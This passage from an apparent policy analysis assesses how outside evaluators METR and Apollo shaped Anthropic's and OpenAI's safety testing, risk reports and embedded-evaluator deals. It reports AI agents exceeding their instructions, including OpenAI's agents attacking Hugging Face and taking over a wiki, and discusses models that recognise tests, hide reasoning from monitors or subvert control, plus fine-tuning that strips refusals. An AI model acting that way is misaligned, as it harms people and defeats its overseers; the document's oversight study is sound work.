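Comparing those two tests with the one in June gives the best sign here that METR influenced Anthropic. For Mythos 5, Anthropic shared little extra information, and METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, less than three months later, Anthropic supplied far more, from benchmark scores to a staff interview. The change closely matches METR's request, though Anthropic may have already planned it. METR did not say how long it had tested Mythos 5, so only the gain in information is clear.

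That would be influence over how Anthropic lets outsiders examine its models, and there is no sign that it extended to the models themselves or their release dates. The access was still not enough for METR's purposes. In its November summary for Mythos 5.2, METR referred readers who wanted its broader view of automation at Anthropic to the October assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

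## Reviews after which companies changed tests or documents

METR's effects on companies have been easiest to trace when it reviewed their work instead of testing their models. In a review, the company explains how it tested for a danger, or why it thinks a risk is low, and METR looks for weaknesses. METR then has a written list of objections, which outsiders can compare with what the company did next. They could rarely do this after a pre-deployment test, because METR usually reported what a model could do without asking the company for specific changes.

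### OpenAI's open-weight models

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that the company cannot add safeguards to such a model or withdraw it after release. So OpenAI had to find out beforehand what someone could do with the model after retraining it to cause harm.

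OpenAI's staff acted as the attacker themselves, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing dangerous requests, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes, and to be better at biology and hacking. They wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks.

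METR (2025) and other outside reviewers examined the method before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. METR read these, questioned OpenAI's researchers and wrote recommendations, but did not report running any tests of its own. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had asked for a review because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such experiments.

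METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency.

| High-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that scores on ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, are reliable | Reran all models on a corrected version, after finding that an earlier one overstated performance |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added lab protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
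| Show how biology and hacking scores change when the model uses more computing power to answer | Did so for one test |
| Say what computing power, expertise and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | Defined this in the paper |
| Show how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Partly addressed |

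OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's tally adds up to eight: five of seven recommendations on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for information. The ninth in OpenAI's count is probably the request for criteria, which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI did not adopt METR's one safeguard suggestion, which METR had marked as low priority. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for the review covered safeguards, but the final version did not.

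The second recommendation in the table shows how a reviewer can improve a test. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so a model's score on the fourth, ProtocolQA, might decide whether OpenAI rated that model High. But if OpenAI's simulated attacker never trained the model on that kind of problem, a low score might only mean that the model lacked training a real attacker could provide. METR asked for more relevant training data, and OpenAI made some. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that the retrained model still fell short of High, and the extra training made that result more convincing.

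OpenAI was less forthcoming about the criteria. METR wanted it to say what results would lead it to rate a model High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat, because a company without fixed criteria can decide what counts as dangerous after it has seen the scores. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process" that also considered threat models and available safeguards. This answer is reasonable for a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers, since a single benchmark can mislead and safeguards do reduce risk, but it is less convincing for a model whose safeguards an attacker can remove. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, but it did not share them or explain how it had registered them.

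In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the assessors' feedback had "led to changes in the final adversarial fine-tuning process". A company's own statement is the best kind of evidence of influence. OpenAI credited the assessors together, and some of them may have made the same suggestions as METR. But OpenAI also counted METR's recommendations separately, so there is little reason to doubt that METR contributed to the change.

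The influence was also narrow. OpenAI had asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, so the share it adopted is weak evidence of whether it would accept a more demanding one. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a worse result would have stopped the release.

OpenAI also made it harder for outsiders to see what the reviewers had changed. METR had originally compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to its request for criteria, a comparison that donors would want to see. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR complied and said that its conclusions were unaffected.

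### A question that corrected Anthropic

In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR began its official review of the report on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and six significant objections, and the published version had nine minor and three significant ones. METR called an objection significant if it added meaningful uncertainty without overturning Anthropic's main conclusion. The drop is not an exact count of Anthropic's corrections, because some of the published objections were new and Anthropic answered some of the earlier ones in conversation.

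The most important correction began with an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5. Anthropic's argument depended partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning while carrying out a complex plan. That claim would be less believable if training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

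Anthropic probably wouldn't have made this correction on its own, or at least not before publishing. Its staff believed the first answer, and METR later said its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunication inside the company. A company can therefore give an outsider a wrong assurance in good faith. This makes OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR accepted without verifying, look somewhat weaker.

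METR may also have influenced how Anthropic trains its models. It had recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the models' reasoning, and it found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction. Anthropic later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem in Opus 4 and two newer models. METR did not take credit for the change, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for it.

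METR tried to check the written answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had taken many claims on trust and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. METR's process is good at catching honest mistakes but would be much less useful against a company that lied.

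### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, six days after it released the model. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version, with a list of the objections it had dropped in response to the revisions.

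According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic's changes resolved two significant objections and six minor ones. In one significant objection, METR pointed out that dangerous goals could arise early in training, when a model learns from ordinary text or from examples of good answers. Anthropic had argued mainly that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards, was unlikely to produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly said what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, and METR wanted claims that a test could prove wrong. Several of the minor objections were about unexplained reasoning, such as Anthropic's statement that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data.

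This is strong evidence that METR's criticism led Anthropic to change the document. Anthropic had already published a version of the report, and it's hard to see why else it would have revised, within three weeks, so many of the passages METR had criticised. The list of changes is METR's own account, but Anthropic saw it before publication and could have vetoed it.

Anthropic did not resolve METR's main objection, which concerned evaluation awareness. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it wanted Anthropic to study how this affected the results. The same problem had led Apollo to decline a formal assessment. METR remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. It also recommended fine-tuning experiments to test how well the model could conceal its reasoning, and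 monitoring close to 100% of the model's actions in Anthropic's coding tool instead of 10%.

Anthropic could resolve most of the dropped objections by rewriting the report, while most of those that remained called for new experiments or better evidence. At least one remaining objection needed only a sentence or two. METR wanted the new report to restore a key assumption from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, because a misaligned model might have more chances to commit sabotage at such a developer. The assumption was still missing on 3 March.

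The review also came too late to affect the release. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. METR could not have had this evidence before the release, when a warning would have been most useful. The review improved Anthropic's explanation of why Opus 4.6 was safe, and the model stayed on sale throughout.

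Anthropic's right to veto the whole review restricted METR more than its right to redact confidential details. Anthropic used its control lightly, having METR rephrase one minor objection to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of Opus 4.5. METR said it aimed to remove general vetoes from future agreements.

### A conclusion METR accepted for other reasons

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

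The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also objected to the wording. The introduction told staff that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this might lead staff to understate the model's abilities.

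Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the other four hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure, because nobody asks the other 11 whether their answers were too low.

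METR again wrote two reviews and published both on 8 May. In the second, it dropped two objections because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. Both changes are small, though disclosing the missing answer corrected a false statement about the company's main evidence.

Both before and after the revisions, METR judged that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations had shown the model's limits and there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field in months of public use. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone.

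METR also thought Anthropic was wrong to consider only full automation, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction of research. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in a policy that took effect in July. Under that policy, the company meets the threshold when AI progress runs, or looks likely to run, at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, explains this definition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The definition covers the danger METR had described, but Anthropic's models were improving quickly, so it may have needed a new threshold regardless of what METR said.

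### The August 2026 report and the missing factor of two

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to low from very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among the limits of its argument that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. That had been METR's main complaint in March, though Anthropic's own staff had worried about it since at least the release of Sonnet 4.5.

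METR reviewed two sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could again have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

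METR had far more information for the section on automated research, which it reviewed as part of its separate assessment of research speed at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but wrote that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

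The disagreement was partly about what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

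Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's public wording was defensible but misleading. Readers of the August report could not tell how close the estimate was to 2. They learned this on 5 November, 12 weeks later, because METR had read the private version and Anthropic let it describe the difference. The public benefited from METR's access, even if Anthropic changed nothing as a result.

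Anthropic had changed its language by then. Earlier that week, as Cotra noted, the company had written in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had been discussing the evidence with Anthropic for months, which is one possible explanation for the change. But Anthropic's models had also improved since July, and a company selling shares has strong legal reasons to disclose a risk that it expects to materialise. Showing that METR caused the change would require publishing a dated exchange like the one METR published for Opus 4.6, with the objection, the old wording and the new wording.

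## Evaluators working inside the companies in 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports when customers already had the models. It had argued since January 2025 that even testing just before release is too late, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. An example came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

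Apollo Research also argued for placing evaluators inside companies, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It added that the danger depends on a company's procedures as much as on its models. For example, a company's monitors may not cover every place where its staff use a model, and testers who receive only the model cannot find this out. Apollo's last reason was evaluation awareness, which had ruined its tests of Opus 4.6.

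This shows that testing at the end misses things, but not that an embedded evaluator would have stopped the attack, which happened even though OpenAI's own staff had all the access they could want. An embedded outsider can, however, tell the public what happened. Moody (2026) wrote that OpenAI had apparently known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before it disclosed the incident. If the main benefit of embedding evaluators is that they can inform the public, the terms on which they may publish matter at least as much as what they can see.

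### A report that four companies could not veto

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot for assessing whole companies instead of single models. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then published the public report in May. METR did not tie the exercise to any product launch and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

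None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was a gain for METR, because some of its earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. But METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol that June again needed OpenAI's approval.

METR also made concessions to get the companies to take part, which it described in a footnote. Any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. A company that expected an embarrassing report would have had the most reason to leave, so silent exits make the industry look better in such reports than it really is. This bias was probably small here, because four of the largest developers stayed to the end.

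The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admitted was subjective. It did not note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR did state that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

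METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It also said it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment.

An author who needs the subject's goodwill may find more claims weak than one who doesn't, though any careful author would cut a claim that was both weak and beside the point. Outsiders can't see how close the decisions were. One reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right for early 2026, when companies faced little outside pressure to let evaluators in. METR deserves credit for publishing the facts that support the criticism, and it stood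 by its conclusions.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

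Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. Its solution was to let outsiders read this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. It compared the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

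The publication terms sounded generous. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that it could not veto publication. It could require redactions only in narrow categories that it had defined in advance, such as customer data, privileged lawyer–client communications, and the architecture of its models. METR could describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thought they were justified, provided it did not reveal what Anthropic had removed.

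Three weeks later, METR published a heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post and had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

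Much of the work is still impressive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the estimate, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR used the free tokens Anthropic provided mostly for data analysis.

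METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the pace were really about 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is a benchmark index on which METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

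A sceptic could reasonably settle on 1.4 from these numbers, which is a serious acceleration but much less alarming than a doubling. METR had other reasons for its estimate, but readers mostly have to take them on trust. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the same point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where he wrote that METR was implying it had a stronger case than it could print. He accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

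Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would then have to trust METR not to lie, but would not have to rely on its judgement on hard scientific questions. She thought METR had come close to this with its August report on the Hugging Face attack, which a careful reader could interpret about as well as she could. The November report fell well short of that standard because Anthropic had removed so much of the evidence.

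METR did at least show readers where information was missing. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, it had published its approach to risk assessment, which covers the disclosure rights it used here. The November report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, which is a clear improvement on the Frontier Risk Report. METR warned, though, that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide.

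### Whether two agreements explain the redactions

Anthropic promised to limit redactions to narrow categories, while METR described a right to redact anything non-public. These statements probably refer to different agreements, since METR published or began three pieces of work on Anthropic that autumn, each under different terms.

| METR's work | Timing | What Anthropic could do to the text | What METR could say about it |
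|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report | Published 20 October | Veto the whole review or redact any part | Disclosed the veto and that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed | 12 August to 29 October; published 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| Work of the embedded team | Announced 15 October | Redact narrow categories defined in advance, with no veto | Describe redactions and say whether they were justified |

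The best evidence for separate agreements comes from the misalignment review. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they had started before the October announcement, did not have the access it described, and expected different terms in future. The assessment of research speed also began two months before the announcement. METR described Anthropic's power over it much more broadly than Anthropic did for the embedded team, and repeated that description in the companion review of Anthropic's automated research section. It looks as if METR did this work under terms from the summer, which were better than a veto but worse than those Anthropic advertised in October.

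This is an inference from dates and wording. The evidence against it is that METR finished the assessment two weeks after the announcement, so Anthropic could have applied its new terms to the text.

The new terms might not have made much difference anyway, because even a narrow category can cover most of the evidence on a particular question. Anthropic gave information about model architectures as one example of a narrow category. In explaining why it needed evaluators, it also said it could not discuss computing power or training publicly. METR's assessment drew on this kind of data, including metrics on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and the computing power that Anthropic devoted to each kind of training.

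Two agreements therefore probably explain the different wording, but may not explain the missing evidence. The embedded team's first full report will be a much better test. In that report, METR's right to say whether a redaction was justified could matter more than the list of categories, because Anthropic would have to expect a public complaint each time it redacted too much.

### Apollo's pilot at OpenAI

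OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors.

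Apollo seems to have chosen the questions for the OpenAI pilot. On 1 October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue. The developer must know that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no inclination to it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect subversive reasoning if there were any. The pilot's four areas, announced more than six weeks later, match these claims one for one. This is good evidence that Apollo influenced what OpenAI agreed to have examined, though Apollo did not need to persuade OpenAI to change a model or a safeguard to do so.

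OpenAI set the limits of Apollo's access, which follows "scoped rules" and is narrower than an employee's. Transluce, another evaluator, got an even smaller arrangement. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, limited to reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests of models that have finished their main training.

In return, Apollo insisted on what it calls meta-transparency, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It considered this essential to the pilot and used the right within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such actions.

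Apollo had made a similar statement about Opus 4.6, but only in the system card, on the day of release. This time it warned readers while the work was under way and before it had any results to protect. If Apollo reports next year that it found no subversion, anyone who saw the warning will know that the finding might mean little. The complaint is also more credible because it was a commercial risk for Apollo, which hopes to sell monitoring tools to companies like OpenAI.

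The right to describe a limit on access does not let an evaluator remove it. On the evidence so far, OpenAI could narrow an evaluation of its own models after an evaluator had announced it, and the evaluator could only report the change. Public criticism may push OpenAI to widen the access, which would make the pilot more useful. Before it agreed the pilot with OpenAI, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in real decisions.

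### What opened the doors

METR and Apollo now work inside the leading companies. Donors will naturally credit the two organizations for this, and both had asked for such access, but arguing for it was clearly not enough by itself. During an online argument in October 2024 about Anthropic's outside testing, a METR staff member suggested embedding a METR employee in a company to observe its processes, and said this would take METR little effort. METR published its case against relying on tests before release three months later. No company publicly promised employee-like access until 20 months after that.

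But access deepened before the summer of 2026. Besides the Frontier Risk Report, METR had a staff member spend three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, who found several new weaknesses. METR, which published a post about the exercise in March, says someone on Anthropic's staff initiated the collaboration. This shows that some people at Anthropic wanted METR's help before any scandal or public pledge. OpenAI later allowed one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to run a similar three-week test of its own monitoring. METR says the results came out in October.

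The agent incidents probably did the most to change the timing. METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and read thousands of logs on laptops supplied by the company, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). By mid-October, as Сизов noted, new cases of agents exceeding their instructions had been emerging every week or two since late August and had strengthened calls for independent checks. Cotra wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents.

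Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the pressure in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge on 12 September, and IT之家 reported that Elon Musk also supported the idea. Anthropic cited the essay in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) and again four weeks later, when it announced the METR team.

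The essay therefore directly caused the October arrangement, but not all of METR's work at Anthropic. METR had started assessing research speed on 12 August, a month before Altman responded to Amodei. The essay was also connected to the incidents. According to Cotra, the incidents and the apparent acceleration of AI progress together led industry leaders, including Amodei, to think that the risk was urgent.

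The White House Accord on Super Intelligence matters more for OpenAI. Companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, a much weaker promise than employee-like access. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly kept the accord but not the pledge, and worried that it was retreating to the easier commitment. He still welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. OpenAI's choice of the accord as its standard suggests that a formal commitment with modest terms can limit what a company does as well as set a minimum.

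Anthropic also had a commercial reason to host outside evaluators. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and IT之家 reported that it was under pressure to assure investors that safety problems would not disrupt the sale. Much of its investor presentation covered its safety measures. Hosting an outside team would help reassure investors whatever the team found.

METR's president also argued the case to lawmakers. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) covers the Hugging Face attack and similar patterns across the industry. But he testified on 30 September, more than two weeks after Amodei and Altman made their pledges, so the hearing can only have affected how the companies carried out the pledges.

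The dates suggest that the incidents and the politics around them determined when companies opened up to outside evaluation, and that the evaluators helped determine what form it took. Amodei's proposal closely resembles what METR had been asking for, and Apollo's four claims became the plan for its pilot. Without the evaluators, the incidents might have led to something quite different. Anthropic's first embedded partner after the essay was Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. METR, a nonprofit that takes no fee, can influence those standards while they are still unsettled, and this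 may well be the most useful thing it is doing inside Anthropic.

### Gyges's case against METR as a check

Gyges wrote the harshest criticism of the arrangement within days of Amodei's essay, before Anthropic had published any terms. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, too small, partly dependent on it for resources, and present only as long as Anthropic allows.

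Gyges considers METR's closeness to the AI companies the most serious problem. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR should hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. Some of the ties are financial. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets its money mainly from people who have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

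METR partly answers this with a rule, stated on its *About METR* page, against taking money from AI companies or their employees. Gyges replies that tokens are the companies' main product and that the free ones METR receives are worth many millions of dollars. No value has been published, so outsiders can't judge whether losing them would hurt METR.

METR's behaviour since then is some evidence against the charge that it will go easy on Anthropic. In November it wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold before the company said so, and it stated at the top of its report how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But METR had already admitted to leaving unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report, partly because of its relationships with the companies. Friendship could also influence which questions an evaluator asks, and published findings would not show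 that.

The objection that there are too few evaluators is harder to answer. Gyges puts METR at about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. The equivalent of two and a half people produced a serious answer to a single question in eleven weeks. But Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how companies train them. Six people can do only a small part of that. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, which implies that more staff would not be enough either.

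The lack of legal authority looks like the strongest objection, though Gyges lists it last and calls it perhaps the least important. Evaluators can be honest about companies where they have friends, and METR can hire more staff, but an evaluator without legal powers can't demand documents or stay once the company wants it gone. Anthropic has never suggested that METR can block a model. Gyges points out that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable oversight powers beyond the right to publish, and chose not to. Anthropic announced the arrangement so publicly that expelling METR would now be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection. But that protection is weakest in the most important cases, when a finding would hurt the company more than a bad headline.

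Gyges also accuses Amodei of deliberately sabotaging regulation by comparing METR to a bank regulator, and METR of complicity for failing to correct him. Gyges supports the claim about motive mainly by showing how bad the comparison is. METR had disclaimed the role of overseer several times before the essay. It wrote that it had not designed the Frontier Risk Report to provide robust accountability, and it had told readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight.

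People who work on embedded evaluation also disagree about its purpose. Apollo wants evaluators to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, as auditors in other dangerous industries do. Cotra thinks this is premature, because companies' claims are too vague to check and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather evaluators investigate open questions and publish what they find, as scientists do. In her view, METR can be useful at Anthropic without a regulator's authority, but it needs to publish its evidence, and in November Anthropic kept most of the best evidence from being published.

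## What the cases share, and how far access should raise an estimate of influence

METR and Apollo started with a few days' use of an unfinished model and now have staff inside the companies. They have been allowed to see many more things than the companies are known to have changed because of them. In the table, "none known" means nobody has publicly linked a change to the evaluator's work, though a company may have made one privately.

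| Case | Version or material | Access window | Control of the text | Known change by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR (then ARC Evals), 2023 | Early versions | Not disclosed | METR had no right to share its findings | None known |
| o1-preview, METR, 2024 | Pre-release version | 6 days | METR wrote its own report | None known |
| GPT-4.5, METR, 2025 | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days | OpenAI wrote the system card, METR its own report | None known |
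| o3, METR, 2025 | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | OpenAI wrote the system card, METR its own report | None known |
| Claude Opus 4, Apollo, 2025 | Early snapshot | Not disclosed | Anthropic published Apollo's summary | Fixed the main fault, but had probably already started |
| GPT-5, METR, 2025 | Checkpoints from 10 July | Three weeks | OpenAI reviewed and redacted | None known |
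| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo, 2025 | Early snapshot | A week or less | Anthropic could redact | None known |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR, 2025 | Early, then final checkpoint | Two weeks | OpenAI's approval required | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo, 2026 | Two checkpoints | At most 8 working days | Apollo co-wrote a paragraph in Anthropic's system card | None known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, 2026 | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Not disclosed | OpenAI's approval required | None known |
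| Claude Opus 5.5, METR, 2026 | Pre-release version | 10 business days | Anthropic could edit, METR approved the wording | None known |
| Review of gpt-oss tests, METR, 2025 | Draft paper and transcripts | Not disclosed | OpenAI had METR remove a comparison of drafts | Adopted nine of 17 recommendations |
| Review of Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR, 2026 | Two versions of the report | About a month | Anthropic could veto | Revised the report, which resolved eight objections |
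| Frontier Risk Report, METR, 2026 | Four companies' best internal models | 16 February to 16 March | No company veto, but redactions and silent exit | None known |
| METR team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and information | Ongoing | Anthropic can redact narrow categories | Too early to say |
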